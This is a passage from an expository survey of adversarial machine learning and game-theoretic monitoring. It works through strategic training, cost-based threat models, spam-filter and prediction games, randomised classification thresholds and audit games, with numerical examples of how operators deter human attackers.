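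If the attacker can try twice, he makes the smaller change first, checks whether the message arrived, and pays for the other 0.9 units only if it did not. His average cost is 54 plus half of 54, or 81, which leaves an average profit of 19. The attack is now profitable because he has a second try and some detection feedback, meaning anything he can observe about the monitor's decisions. If a failed first attempt also loses him an account worth 40, his average payoff drops to −1 and he again does not attack.

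Nothing about the filter's model changed between these three cases, so the standard threat model would give the same answer in all of them.

### Training against an opponent with a goal

*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) changes only the attacker's goal in the standard model. The attacker may still alter each image by up to *ε* without penalty, but he picks the change that maximises his utility *u*(*y*, *ŷ*), which is how much he gains when an image with correct label *y* receives the label *ŷ*. The standard attacker is the special case in which every wrong label has a utility of 1.

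The designer may not know the utility, so strategic training, as they call their method, works with a set *U* of plausible ones:

minimise over *θ* the highest average error that any opponent with a utility in *U* can cause.

Training against the utilities in *U* is adversarial training if *U* contains every possible utility, and ordinary training if it contains only the utility of an opponent who gains nothing from any error. A smaller *U* leaves the model fewer attacks to resist but may leave out the real attacker's utility.

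In the main experiments the designer knows only roughly what the opponent wants. "Semantic" opponents gain from errors within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat. "Anti-semantic" opponents gain from errors across categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck. For one common type of network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, the shares of images classified correctly were as follows, with an anti-semantic opponent in the middle column:

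| Training method | Unaltered images | Anti-semantic opponent | Standard attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 13.3 points. Strategic training lowers it by 8 points and protects better against the opponent it is designed for, but worse against one who gains from any error.

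Strategic training helps more when the designer knows the opponent's incentives more precisely. When the opponent gained from only one wrong label per class, and the designer knew which, accuracy under attack was 76.6% with strategic training and 68.6% with adversarial training. Strategic training also reached 90.6% on unaltered images, close to the accuracy of an undefended model. Against semantic opponents, it improved accuracy under attack by only about 3 points over adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower. Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest that strategic training helps most when the opponent wants labels that are hard to reach anyway, because adversarial training then concentrates on easier labels that the opponent does not want.

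Some of the gains from strategic training depend on the set-up. On a dataset of German road signs, ResNet18 reached 64.9% accuracy against semantic opponents with strategic training and 55.4% with adversarial training. The two methods used different batch sizes (the number of images per training step), each chosen to suit the method. With the same batch size as adversarial training, strategic training reached 57.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell below that of adversarial training.

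The designer can also guess the attacker's utility wrongly. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this with an opponent who knows which errors the designer has ignored and aims for exactly those. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, an older type of network, a model trained against anti-semantic opponents classified 23.8% of images correctly against this opponent, compared with 46.4% for adversarial training. Against the expected opponent, the figures were 69.8% and 56.8%. The designer therefore gains 13 percentage points if the assumption is right and loses 22.6 if it is wrong. Judged only on accuracy under attack, the assumption has to be right about 63% of the time to be worth making. Training against semantic opponents gives a similar threshold, about 65%. Higher accuracy on unaltered images would lower both thresholds.

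Mixing other opponents into the training reduces the damage from guessing the opponent wrong. But when each class had one target, even a uniform mixture of all possible opponents protected less well against the worst of them than adversarial training did.

Past attacks may help a defender guess what an attacker wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues recovered the attacker's whole utility table from the errors of an undefended model, given the number of targets per class. Errors alone were less informative with an adversarially trained model, because many attacks failed and the resulting labels did not show what the attacker had been aiming for. The attackers were simulated, so they followed the assumed rules by construction.

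Most monitors have only two labels, so choosing *U* is simpler than in these experiments and depends mainly on whether anyone gains from false alarms. If nobody does, the designer can limit the defence to attacks that pass as benign. The experiments leave out the cost of each change, so they show the value of knowing an attacker's goal but not the value of knowing his budget.

### Attackers in research and in practice

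Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers that proposed defences under the standard rules, many of them motivated by security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes too small for a person to notice, but found no compelling example.

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, and his viewers will not mind as long as they can follow the fight. He is limited by how much the stream is worth to them, since disguising it can reduce its value. Papers on adversarial examples often used the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

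They also described the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, since each had some error rate on ordinary data, and many of the defences raised that rate. A spammer who sends his messages without rewording them is making the same attack, which is worthwhile for him as long as the detection rate is below the deterrence threshold.

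Gilmer and colleagues tested how far protection under the standard rules extends, using the digit classifier built by Mądry and colleagues, which was the best available at the time. They altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also caused an error, after a median of six tries and without access to the model.

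Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought error rates on ordinary data were a poor guide to security, because it also matters whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. An error that almost never occurs by chance can still be useful to someone who knows how to produce it.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by a group from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and that both attackers and defenders base their decisions on cost. It quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, rather than computing an adversarial example.

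In one case study, Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The early layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. All four layers combine machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. The researchers call such a system invisible because its response can come late and reflects several layers at once. A spammer may not know which layer stopped him, or even that anything did, so he has much less to learn from than an attacker who can read the model's gradients.

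Another case study looked for adversarial examples directly. A security company supplied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which its deep-learning detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades. The website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 such evasive pages.

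However, this sample contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A highly successful adversarial example would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so it would not have been among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none involving adversarial examples, but victims may not recognise such an attack. They concede they cannot prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

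The remaining case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect. The ranking rewarded using few queries. The winning team used 320 and was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who loses money with each day of delay might well have preferred to make the 288 extra queries and finish sooner. Research papers seldom account for such costs. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars and none included the attackers' labour.

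More recent work mostly agrees. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies monitors that look for intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see such a monitor's gradients and usually cannot query it, and changing one feature tends to change others. The paper considers blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, more practical than gradient-based attacks. However, it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder has been shown to use gradients, so it is not independent evidence for that claim.

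### What robustness has to be worth

Even if gradient attacks are rare, an operator may want protection in case they come. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when a robust model, one that resists such attacks, is worth its lower accuracy. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving training costs aside, the robust model is then worthwhile if

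*c*ₐ·*p*·(*A* − *z*) > *c*ₙ·(1 − *p*)·*z*.

With equal costs this simplifies to *z* < *pA*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs 20 times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can be about 16 percentage points less accurate and still be worthwhile. In Raff and colleagues' example, an honest borrower who received a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

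The same comparison applies to models that resist only some attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, the CIFAR-10 figures in the table imply that adversarial training beats ordinary training against anti-semantic opponents only when more than 16.5% of images are attacks. For strategic training, the threshold is 9.8%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a similar calculation for a different defence, which was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Few monitors have attack rates that high, so the case for robustness usually depends on errors on attacks being much more harmful than ordinary errors.

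Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. But their formula has the weakness of any fixed attack rate, because the rate, *p*, is the same whichever model the company chooses. Suppose a spammer must change a message by one unit to get past an ordinary filter and by two to get past a robust one. If each unit costs him 60 and getting through is worth 100, he will attack the ordinary filter but not the robust one. The benefit of the robust model then includes the attacks it deters. If the ordinary filter became known as easy to beat, its attack rate would also rise.

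### Choosing a threat model

The best argument for the worst-case model is that it doesn't require guessing motives. Some attackers do want false alarms. A business might try to get a competitor's invoices sent to junk folders, and a vandal may be happy with any error. For them, the 1,000 legitimate messages near the threshold are targets too. A defence designed against a profit-seeking spammer would miss these attacks, while adversarial training covers them even if nobody anticipated them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out powerful future adversaries who target machine-learning models.

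The argument is weaker for attackers with large budgets. A spammer who values success at 1,000 will move 16.7 units, so a guarantee for changes of up to 1.67 units doesn't cover him. The guarantee also applies to only one way of measuring the size of a change, as the altered backgrounds showed. Researchers often only estimate the guarantee, by running the best attacks they know of. Gilmer and colleagues cite work that found 18 proposed defences to be weaker than first reported.

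The worst-case model is therefore most useful for testing a component before release, especially if a single successful attack would be disastrous or attackers can obtain a copy of the model. Someone with a copy of an antivirus program can privately test disguised malware as often as he likes, so failed attempts have few consequences for him and the monitor's secrecy doesn't protect it. Incentive models are more useful for setting thresholds, choosing which features to rely on and deciding whether robust training is worthwhile, because these decisions depend on how many people will attack and how much they will do to evade detection.

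An operator can also use payoffs to choose *ε* and then apply the worst-case model within that limit. If estimates of an attacker's gain range from 50 to 300 and each unit of change costs him at least 60, the limit should be five units. If software lowers the cost of disguise to 20 per unit, the limit becomes 15. A model that withstands changes that large may be too inaccurate to use, in which case the operator would do better to look for features that are harder to fake.

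## Games over what the attacker submits

An operator who expects attackers to disguise their submissions can choose the monitor's rule with those disguises in mind. The attackers will then respond to the new rule, so the operator has to anticipate at least that response too. In the games that model this contest, the attacker chooses the features the monitor receives, and the operator chooses how to classify them. The games differ in who moves first and what each side knows.

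### A filter that expects disguises

Dalvi and colleagues gave both sides a payoff. The operator gains for each correct label and loses for each error and each feature it measures. The attacker gains a fixed amount when a malicious message passes as innocent and loses some for each feature he changes, while benign users change nothing.

The filter in their model is naive Bayes, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. Each word contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so words typical of legitimate mail lower the score. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold. Suppose a message scores 3 points too high, and that adding "seminar" lowers the score by 1.4, "syntax" by 1.0 and "thesis" by 0.8, at a cost of 1 per word. No two of these words are enough,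 so the spammer needs all three, and he adds them if getting through is worth more to him than their total cost of 3. With long word lists and unequal costs, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly. Dalvi and colleagues approximate the answer by rounding the scores.

The operator then adds up, for each message it receives, the probabilities of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into that one. In an invented example, 70 of every thousand messages contain "offer" without "seminar", and 60 of these are spam. Another 32 contain both words, and two of these are spam. A filter that counts all errors equally flags "offer" on its own and passes messages with both words. The spammers respond by adding "seminar" to their 60 messages. Now 62 of the 92 messages with both words are spam, and the ten that contain only "offer" are all legitimate.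 The adjusted filter therefore reverses both decisions. It catches 62 spam messages and raises 30 false alarms, whereas the old filter would miss all 62 and flag ten legitimate messages.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Getting a message through was worth 20 to the simulated spammer. When a false alarm was ten times as bad as a missed spam message, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

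| What the spammer can do | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add words, at 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms, at 1 per word | 408 | 164 |

The adjusted filter also raised fewer false alarms, at most one compared with two. Spammers usually disguise obvious spam, so a message that looks like obvious spam is more likely to be legitimate, as with the ten "offer" messages.

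These were favourable conditions. The operator knew exactly what each change cost the spammer and what a delivery was worth to him. The spammer knew the original filter perfectly but assumed that the operator was unaware of him. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer a classifier.

A more basic limit is that each side adapts only once. In the invented example, the spammers' best response to the adjusted filter is to leave out "seminar" again. Dalvi and colleagues ran a simplified version of the contest over many rounds and found that, when spammers could add words, the operator's payoff alternated between two values. The filter began to treat the added words as suspicious, so the spammers dropped them, and the filter then stopped treating them as suspicious. The adjusted filter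 still beat an ordinary one in every round.

A Nash equilibrium would end the cycle, but Dalvi and colleagues proved existence only for a special case, in which each possible change either costs one unit or is impossible. They expected equilibria to be too hard to compute in general. They also thought it highly unrealistic to assume that the opponent plays optimally.

### Prediction games

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) restricts the problem enough to make equilibria computable. In its game, the operator chooses a classifier's weights while a data generator chooses how to transform the data. Neither sees the other's choice, but each knows both cost functions. In the spam version, the data generator represents all senders together, and the model can exclude changes to legitimate mail. The operator's cost increases with errors and with large weights,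 which tend to make a classifier less reliable on new data. The data generator's cost increases when the filter catches spam and when messages differ more from their original form.

A stripped-down version with one feature shows how the game works. Let *x* be the amount of sales language in spam, which is 10 if the spammer does not hold back, and let *w* be the weight the filter gives it. The payoffs are

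operator: *wx* − *w*²/2

spammer: −*wx* − (10 − *x*)²/2.

The operator's best response is *w* = *x*, and the spammer's is *x* = 10 − *w*. An operator who fits the filter to old spam sets *w* at 10 and expects a payoff of 50. The spammer then removes all the sales language, and the operator gets −50. Refitting after each change leads to the same kind of cycle as the payment company's monthly refits. The only Nash equilibrium is *w* = *x* = 5, which gives the operator 12.5.

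The operator can do better by committing to a weight first. It then chooses the *w* that maximises *w*(10 − *w*) − *w*²/2, which is about 3.3 and gives a payoff of 16.7. The spammer's payoff also rises, from −37.5 to −27.8, partly because he dilutes his message less. Relying less on a feature that attackers can change can therefore benefit both sides, which could not happen in a zero-sum game.

Brückner and Scheffer published a Stackelberg version in 2011, for attackers who see the classifier before they act. To solve it, the operator must work out the attacker's best response to every classifier it considers, which puts one optimisation problem inside another. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) consider this version usually too pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies don't publish full details of their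 defences.

If the simultaneous version has two equilibria, the operator may prepare for one while the attacker plays the other, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. The 2009 paper gave conditions for a single equilibrium, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. Brückner and colleagues replaced the theorem with a new version that guarantees exactly one equilibrium if the cost functions are smooth and convex, the players' losses have the same curvature, and the penalties on large weights and altered data are together strong enough. So if attackers face only a small penalty for altering their data, the operator has to keep its weights smaller for the guarantee to hold.

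Brückner and colleagues call the condition on curvature a crucial restriction, because the equilibrium may not be unique if the players' costs differ arbitrarily. The theorem also requires features that can vary continuously, but a word is either in a message or not. Treating such features as continuous typically makes the classifier more defensive than it needs to be, though less defensive than a classifier built for the worst case.

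### When honest people adapt

Someone may change his features to suit a classifier without being an attacker. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as behaviour that gives someone an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. In its model, the operator first publishes its classifier. Each person sees it and can then change his features at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a person who would otherwise be rejected is willing to change his features to gain acceptance if doing so costs less than 2. The operator's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by their original features. It knows what changes cost, but has to learn from labelled examples who deserves acceptance.

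In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school finds that the number of books in a child's home predicts success. Suppose the good students are exactly the children whose homes have more than 50 books, and a book costs 0.02. If the school admits children from homes with more than 50 books, any family can qualify for 1.02 or less, so they all do and the rule becomes useless. If the school instead requires 150 books, families that started with more than 50 can qualify for less than 2. The others would have to spend at least 2, which isn't worthwhile for them, so the school admits exactly the good students.

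This trick works for a broad class of costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable, where moving from *x* to *y* costs max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}. The price of the extra books is one example. Someone who wants to be accepted moves to the acceptable point that costs least to reach, so the operator loses nothing by also accepting every point that costs more. The best classifier is therefore a threshold on *c*₂, and the labelled examples are needed only to set it. Hardt and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy, even if the true classes follow a pattern that is computationally hard to learn. But for general costs, even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

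Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. The costs represented the spammer's lost revenue. Removing a link hurts revenue, for example, but changing the number of words hardly matters. The algorithm beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and its cost estimates were partly wrong. But the gaming was simulated, and they describe their cost figures as rather arbitrary.

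Accuracy also does not measure the costs to honest people. In the school example, a family with 60 books has to spend 1.80 on another 90 to get a place its child already deserved, and this spending does not reduce the school's payoff. If the school required 120 books, deserving families would save up to 0.60 each, but families with 21 to 50 books would also get in.

Avoiding a spam filter's flags can also take effort for benign users. A newsletter publisher may have to reword every issue, and a new shop may have to wait until its domain is old enough to look trustworthy. A low false-positive rate may partly reflect the effort benign users have already made to avoid being flagged.

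### Choosing a threshold at random

The models so far use one fixed classifier at a time. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio let the operator choose any classifier and randomize its choice. The operator and the attacker move simultaneously, and both know all the payoffs and how benign users behave.

The attacker chooses a set of features that brings him a reward *R*. He keeps the reward even if the monitor flags him, but a flag costs him *k*. The payoffs are

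attacker: *R* without a flag, *R* − *k* with one

operator: −(attacker's payoff) − *F* × (share of benign users flagged).

The scaled false-alarm cost *F* is the cost of one false alarm multiplied by the number of benign users per attacker. If one user in five is an attacker and a false alarm costs 20, *F* is 4 × 20 = 80.

As in the spam game, false alarms keep this game from being zero-sum. But the attacker has no influence over them, so adding the operator's losses from them to his payoff would not change his decisions. This addition makes the game zero-sum and leaves its equilibria unchanged. The operator's equilibrium strategy therefore gives it the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the attacker does, and linear programming can find this strategy.

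The number of possible classifiers is still enormous, because twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations and a classifier may flag any subset of them. Dritsoula and colleagues simplify the problem by showing that only the probability of flagging each combination matters. In equilibrium this probability never falls as the attacker's reward rises, since otherwise he could earn more at no greater risk. The operator can produce any such pattern by drawing a random threshold and flagging every combination whose reward is at or above it. The operator can therefore consider only thresholds on the attacker's reward without doing worse.

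This resembles the result for strategic classification, where the best rule is a threshold on costs. In both models, attackers' gains or costs determine the boundary between acceptable and suspicious behaviour. A standard method such as logistic regression assumes a boundary of a fixed shape, which may not match the one determined by those gains or costs.

### A worked case

Suppose an app store looks for malicious apps, which earn money until the store removes them. Their developers keep what they have earned. An attacker chooses among three levels of activity, with rewards of 10, 20 and 30, and loses 40 in future income if detected. Of the benign apps, 70% operate at the lowest level, 20% at the middle level and 10% at the highest. The scaled false-alarm cost is 80.

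In equilibrium, the store never flags apps at the lowest level, and it flags a quarter of those at the middle level and half of those at the highest. The attackers choose the three levels with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The last two columns show what the store would gain and lose by flagging every app at a level, compared with flagging none:

| Reward | Chance of a flag | Attacker's payoff | Gain from caught attackers | Cost of false alarms |
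|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | 80 × 0.7 = 56 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | 80 × 0.2 = 16 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 40 × 0.2 = 8 | 80 × 0.1 = 8 |

An attacker earns 10 at every level, so he cannot gain by switching levels. The store breaks even on flags at the upper two levels, so it is willing to randomise whether it flags there. Flagging at the lowest level would lose the store far more than it gained.

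To produce these chances, the store sets the threshold at 20 with probability 0.25 and at 30 with probability 0.25, and otherwise flags nothing. In general, the probability of each threshold above the lowest level in use is the step in reward divided by the detection cost, here 10/40. At levels where the store sometimes flags, the share of attackers is *F*/*k* times the share of benign users, here twice as large. Attackers therefore imitate benign users only partly. They keep the same two-to-one ratio between the middle and highest levels, but 60% of them operate at these levels, compared with 30% of benign users.

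If one app in five is malicious, malicious apps make up a third of the middle level and a third of the highest level. A classifier trained on this data would give the two levels the same score, so a monitor that ranks apps only by how likely they are to be malicious would treat them the same. But the store must flag the highest level twice as often, because otherwise every attacker would move there.

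The store's detection rate is just 20%, with a false-positive rate of 10%. These figures look poor, but the monitor also limits what attackers try to earn. The following table compares random thresholds with fixed rules that the attacker knows:

| Rule | Attacker's best choice | Attacker's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 30 | 30 | −30 |
| Flag 30 | 20 | 20 | −28 |
| Flag 20 and 30 | 10 | 10 | −34 |
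| Flag everything | 30 | −10 | −70 |
| Random thresholds | any | 10 | −18 |

No other fixed rule gives the store more than −28, so randomising improves its payoff by 10. An attacker can avoid a fixed threshold by staying below it, but with a random threshold, every increase in reward also raises the risk of detection.

The store can publish its probabilities, since its payoff is −18 whatever the attacker does. Commitment cut the payment company's costs by about two-thirds, but it doesn't help here because the attacker's best choice is always the worst one for the store.

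The store has to keep each draw secret. Suppose it draws one threshold every morning, and attackers can discover that threshold by submitting a few test apps. They then choose the most rewarding level that is safe that day and earn 22.5 on average. The store's payoff falls to −30.5, which is worse than if it always flagged the highest level. Drawing a new threshold for every app avoids this problem.

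It is less clear why attackers would choose the predicted proportions. Each attacker earns 10 at any level, so none has a reason to randomise in exactly those proportions. One answer is that the proportions describe a population of attackers. If too many choose the highest level, the store gains by flagging it more often, and some of them leave that level. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge doubts about mixed strategies and point to studies of athletes who randomise much as equilibrium theory predicts. They add that the operator's guarantee also holds against an attacker who follows a fixed script.

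### How much the assumptions matter

The store does not need to know the cost of false alarms precisely, because any value of *F* between 40 and about 133 leads to the same chances of a flag. Above that range, the store stops flagging the middle level and the attacker's payoff rises from 10 to 20. Dritsoula and colleagues found the same staircase pattern in their simulations.

The detection cost matters more. If a flag costs the attacker 30 instead of 40, his payoffs at the three levels are 10, 12.5 and 15, so every attacker moves to the highest level. Overestimating the cost by even 1 would have the same effect. However, the store's payoff changes only gradually. With a true cost of 30 it gets −23, compared with −20.7 if it had known the true cost. The model is therefore a better guide to what the operator should do than to what attackers will do.

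Mistakes about benign users can also reduce the store's payoff only slightly. Suppose that 40% of benign apps, rather than 70%, operate at the lowest level, 40% at the middle level and 20% at the highest. The store should then flag only apps at the highest level, a quarter of the time, which gives it a payoff of −24. If it keeps its old flagging probabilities, it gets −26. It may be a more serious problem that benign developers adapt too. Those at the highest level face a 50% chance of a flag, so some may scale back harmless apps. The model leaves out this loss, although attackers would also have fewer benign apps to hide among.

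The model assumes that attackers keep their reward after detection, which limits where it applies. Dritsoula and colleagues consider this reasonable for fake news and malicious apps, where harm occurs before detection, but not for a spam filter that stops a message before anyone reads it. Suppose an attacker in the worked case loses his reward when the monitor flags him, in addition to the penalty of 40. His payoffs at the three levels, from lowest to highest, become 10, 5 and −5, so he stays at the lowest level and the operator is flagging more than it needs to. Flagging probabilities of about 17% and 29% at the upper two levels would be enough to keep him there. They would lower the false-positive rate from 10% to about 6% and improve the operator's payoff from −18 to −15.

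The model also assumes that a detected attacker loses the same amount at every level and that the operator gains that amount. Dritsoula and colleagues note, though, that tax fines, for example, usually depend on how much the taxpayer hid. The harm from an attack can differ from the attacker's reward without changing the equilibrium strategies, but then commitment may become valuable again. If the store loses 60 from an attack at the highest level, its equilibrium payoff is −24. If it committed to flagging the upper levels slightly more often, all attackers would move to the lowest level and its payoff would be about −18.

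Dritsoula and colleagues also used the model to estimate the value of a new feature. In their example, a network operator counts how often each user accesses a valuable server, then adds a second feature, the share of the user's connection attempts that fail, which tends to be high for attackers searching for weak points. The operator's payoff rises while attackers are unaware of the new feature. Once they know about it and adjust, the operator keeps only a small part of the gain. Testing the feature on past attacks would miss this adjustment and could greatly overstate the feature's value.

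### When the operator does not know the attacker's payoffs

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) relax several of these assumptions in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. They consider it unreasonable to let detected attackers keep their reward in cases such as bank fraud, so in their model the gain from an undetected attack and the loss from a detected one can take any values. The model also allows several types of attacker with different payoffs. The operator knows how common each type is, but not which one it is facing.

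The operator's problem remains manageable because it can work with limits on what each type earns. Let *u* be what an attacker gains from a particular attack if the monitor misses it, and *l* what he loses if the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags it with probability *π*, his expected payoff is *u* − *π*(*u* + *l*). To keep this at or below a limit *G*, the operator needs

*π* ≥ (*u* − *G*) / (*u* + *l*).

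With several types, the operator uses the highest probability that any of them requires. One limit per type therefore defines its whole strategy, however many combinations of features there are. The monitor calculates *π* for each event, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and flags the event if the number is below *π*.

The answer can change when there are different types of attacker. In the original app store case, where attackers keep their reward, imagine that half are established developers who lose 40 when flagged and half are newcomers who lose only 20. The store's best chances of flagging the lowest, middle and highest levels are now 0, 25% and 75%. Established developers earn 10 at either the lowest or the middle level, and avoid the highest. Newcomers earn 15 at either the middle or the highest level. The store's payoff is −22.5.

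If the store instead assumed that every attacker loses the average of 30, it would flag a third of the apps at the middle level and two-thirds of those at the highest, for a payoff of −24. If it ignored the newcomers and used the original probabilities, its payoff would be −23. In this case, the store does better by planning for only one of the real types than for an average that matches none of them.

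Roussillon and Loiseau also show that an operator can fit its limits to labelled data without knowing in advance how benign users behave. The guaranteed accuracy does not fall as the number of feature combinations grows, so the method can handle monitors with many features. They illustrate the method with simulations, including a fraud game based on a public dataset of credit card transactions, and extend it to operators who keep updating the classifier as they receive feedback.

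The operator still needs a list of attacker types and a reasonable estimate of what each one gains and loses. The model also treats the attacker's gain as the operator's loss, although Roussillon and Loiseau note that the model works if the loss is a fixed fraction of the gain. This assumption is plausible when a bank has to reimburse a customer for stolen money, but less so for spam, where the annoyance to thousands of recipients may far exceed the spammer's income.

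Some attackers may have almost nothing to lose. In the app store, a developer with a disposable account and no future income to protect would choose the highest level however likely he was to be flagged, because he keeps the 30 either way. The store could discourage him only by removing his app before he had earned much, or by making new accounts more expensive.

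## Games over where the monitor looks

A flag often only puts an event in a queue for a human analyst. Even after software has merged related alerts and discarded obvious mistakes, there are typically far more than analysts have time to investigate (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019, *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*). The operator has to choose which alerts to check, and an attacker who can predict that choice will prefer attacks that raise alerts the operator won't check. In the games that model this problem, the operator divides a limited amount of checking among targets or types of alert, and the attacker picks one to exploit.

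### Two queues and one analyst

Suppose alerts arrive in two queues, A and B, and an analyst has time to clear one a day. When an attack lands in queue A, the attacker gains 100 if the analyst doesn't check that queue and loses 60 if the analyst does. For an attack in queue B, the gain is 40 and the loss is still 60.

If the analyst checks queue A every day because it holds the more valuable attacks, the attacker uses queue B and earns 40 without risk. Strict alternation is worse, because he always attacks the queue that isn't being checked and earns 70 on average. Any fixed order has this weakness when the analyst runs out of time before finishing the list.

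Now let the analyst choose the day's queue at random. If the coverage of a queue is the probability that the analyst checks it, the attacker's expected payoffs are

queue A: 100 − 160 × (coverage of A)

queue B: 40 − 100 × (coverage of B).

The two coverages add up to 1. The attacker chooses whichever queue gives him the higher payoff, so the operator minimizes his payoff by making the payoffs from the two queues equal. They are equal at coverages of 0.615 and 0.385, where each is about 1.5.

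Deterring him completely takes coverages of 0.625 and 0.4, or 1.025 units of checking, a budget only 2.5% larger. The extra checking matters far more to the operator than to the attacker. Suppose the operator loses 100 or 40 when an attack gets through and nothing when the analyst catches it:

| Coverage of A and B | Attacker's choice | Attacker's payoff | Operator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
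| 1 and 0 | B | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | A | 20 | 50 |
| 0.62 and 0.38 | B | 2 | 24.8 |
| Just above 0.625 and 0.4 | no attack | 0 | 0 |

The last 2.5% of the budget prevents a loss of almost 25. Checking the queues evenly does worse than always checking A because it sends the attacker to the queue where he does more damage, even though he gains less.

### Security games

The third row of the table gives the solution of a small Stackelberg security game. In these games, a defender with limited resources commits to a level of coverage for each of several targets, and an attacker who knows those levels picks a target. Researchers first developed these games for physical security, for example in a system for Los Angeles International Airport described in 2008.

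A standard way to solve such a game is to find, for each target, the defender's best coverages among those that make that target the attacker's best response. The defender then uses the best of these solutions. Each step is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even with many targets. In the two-queue game, the operator's smallest achievable loss is 38.5 if the attacker prefers A and 24.6 if he prefers B. The operator therefore covers A slightly more than is needed to make the attacker's payoffs equal, so that the attacker chooses B.

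### Audit games

The operator of the two queues could also deter both attacks without any extra checking, by raising the penalty. At a penalty of just over 63 instead of 60, one unit is enough. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, add this choice to the security game. Their main example is a hospital whose employees may look at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can audit one of *n* possible violations. It chooses the probability of auditing each one and a punishment *x* between 0 and 1, and the employee then chooses a violation. If he picks one that the hospital audits with probability *p*, the payoffs are

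hospital: *p*·(payoff if audited) + (1 − *p*)·(payoff if not) − *ax*

employee: *p*·(payoff if audited − *x*) + (1 − *p*)·(payoff if not).

The term *ax* is the hospital's loss from being a harsh employer, for example through lower productivity in a fearful workplace. The hospital bears this loss whether or not it catches anyone. Because the hospital commits to its audit probabilities, a heavier punishment doesn't lead it to audit less, unlike in the inspection game.

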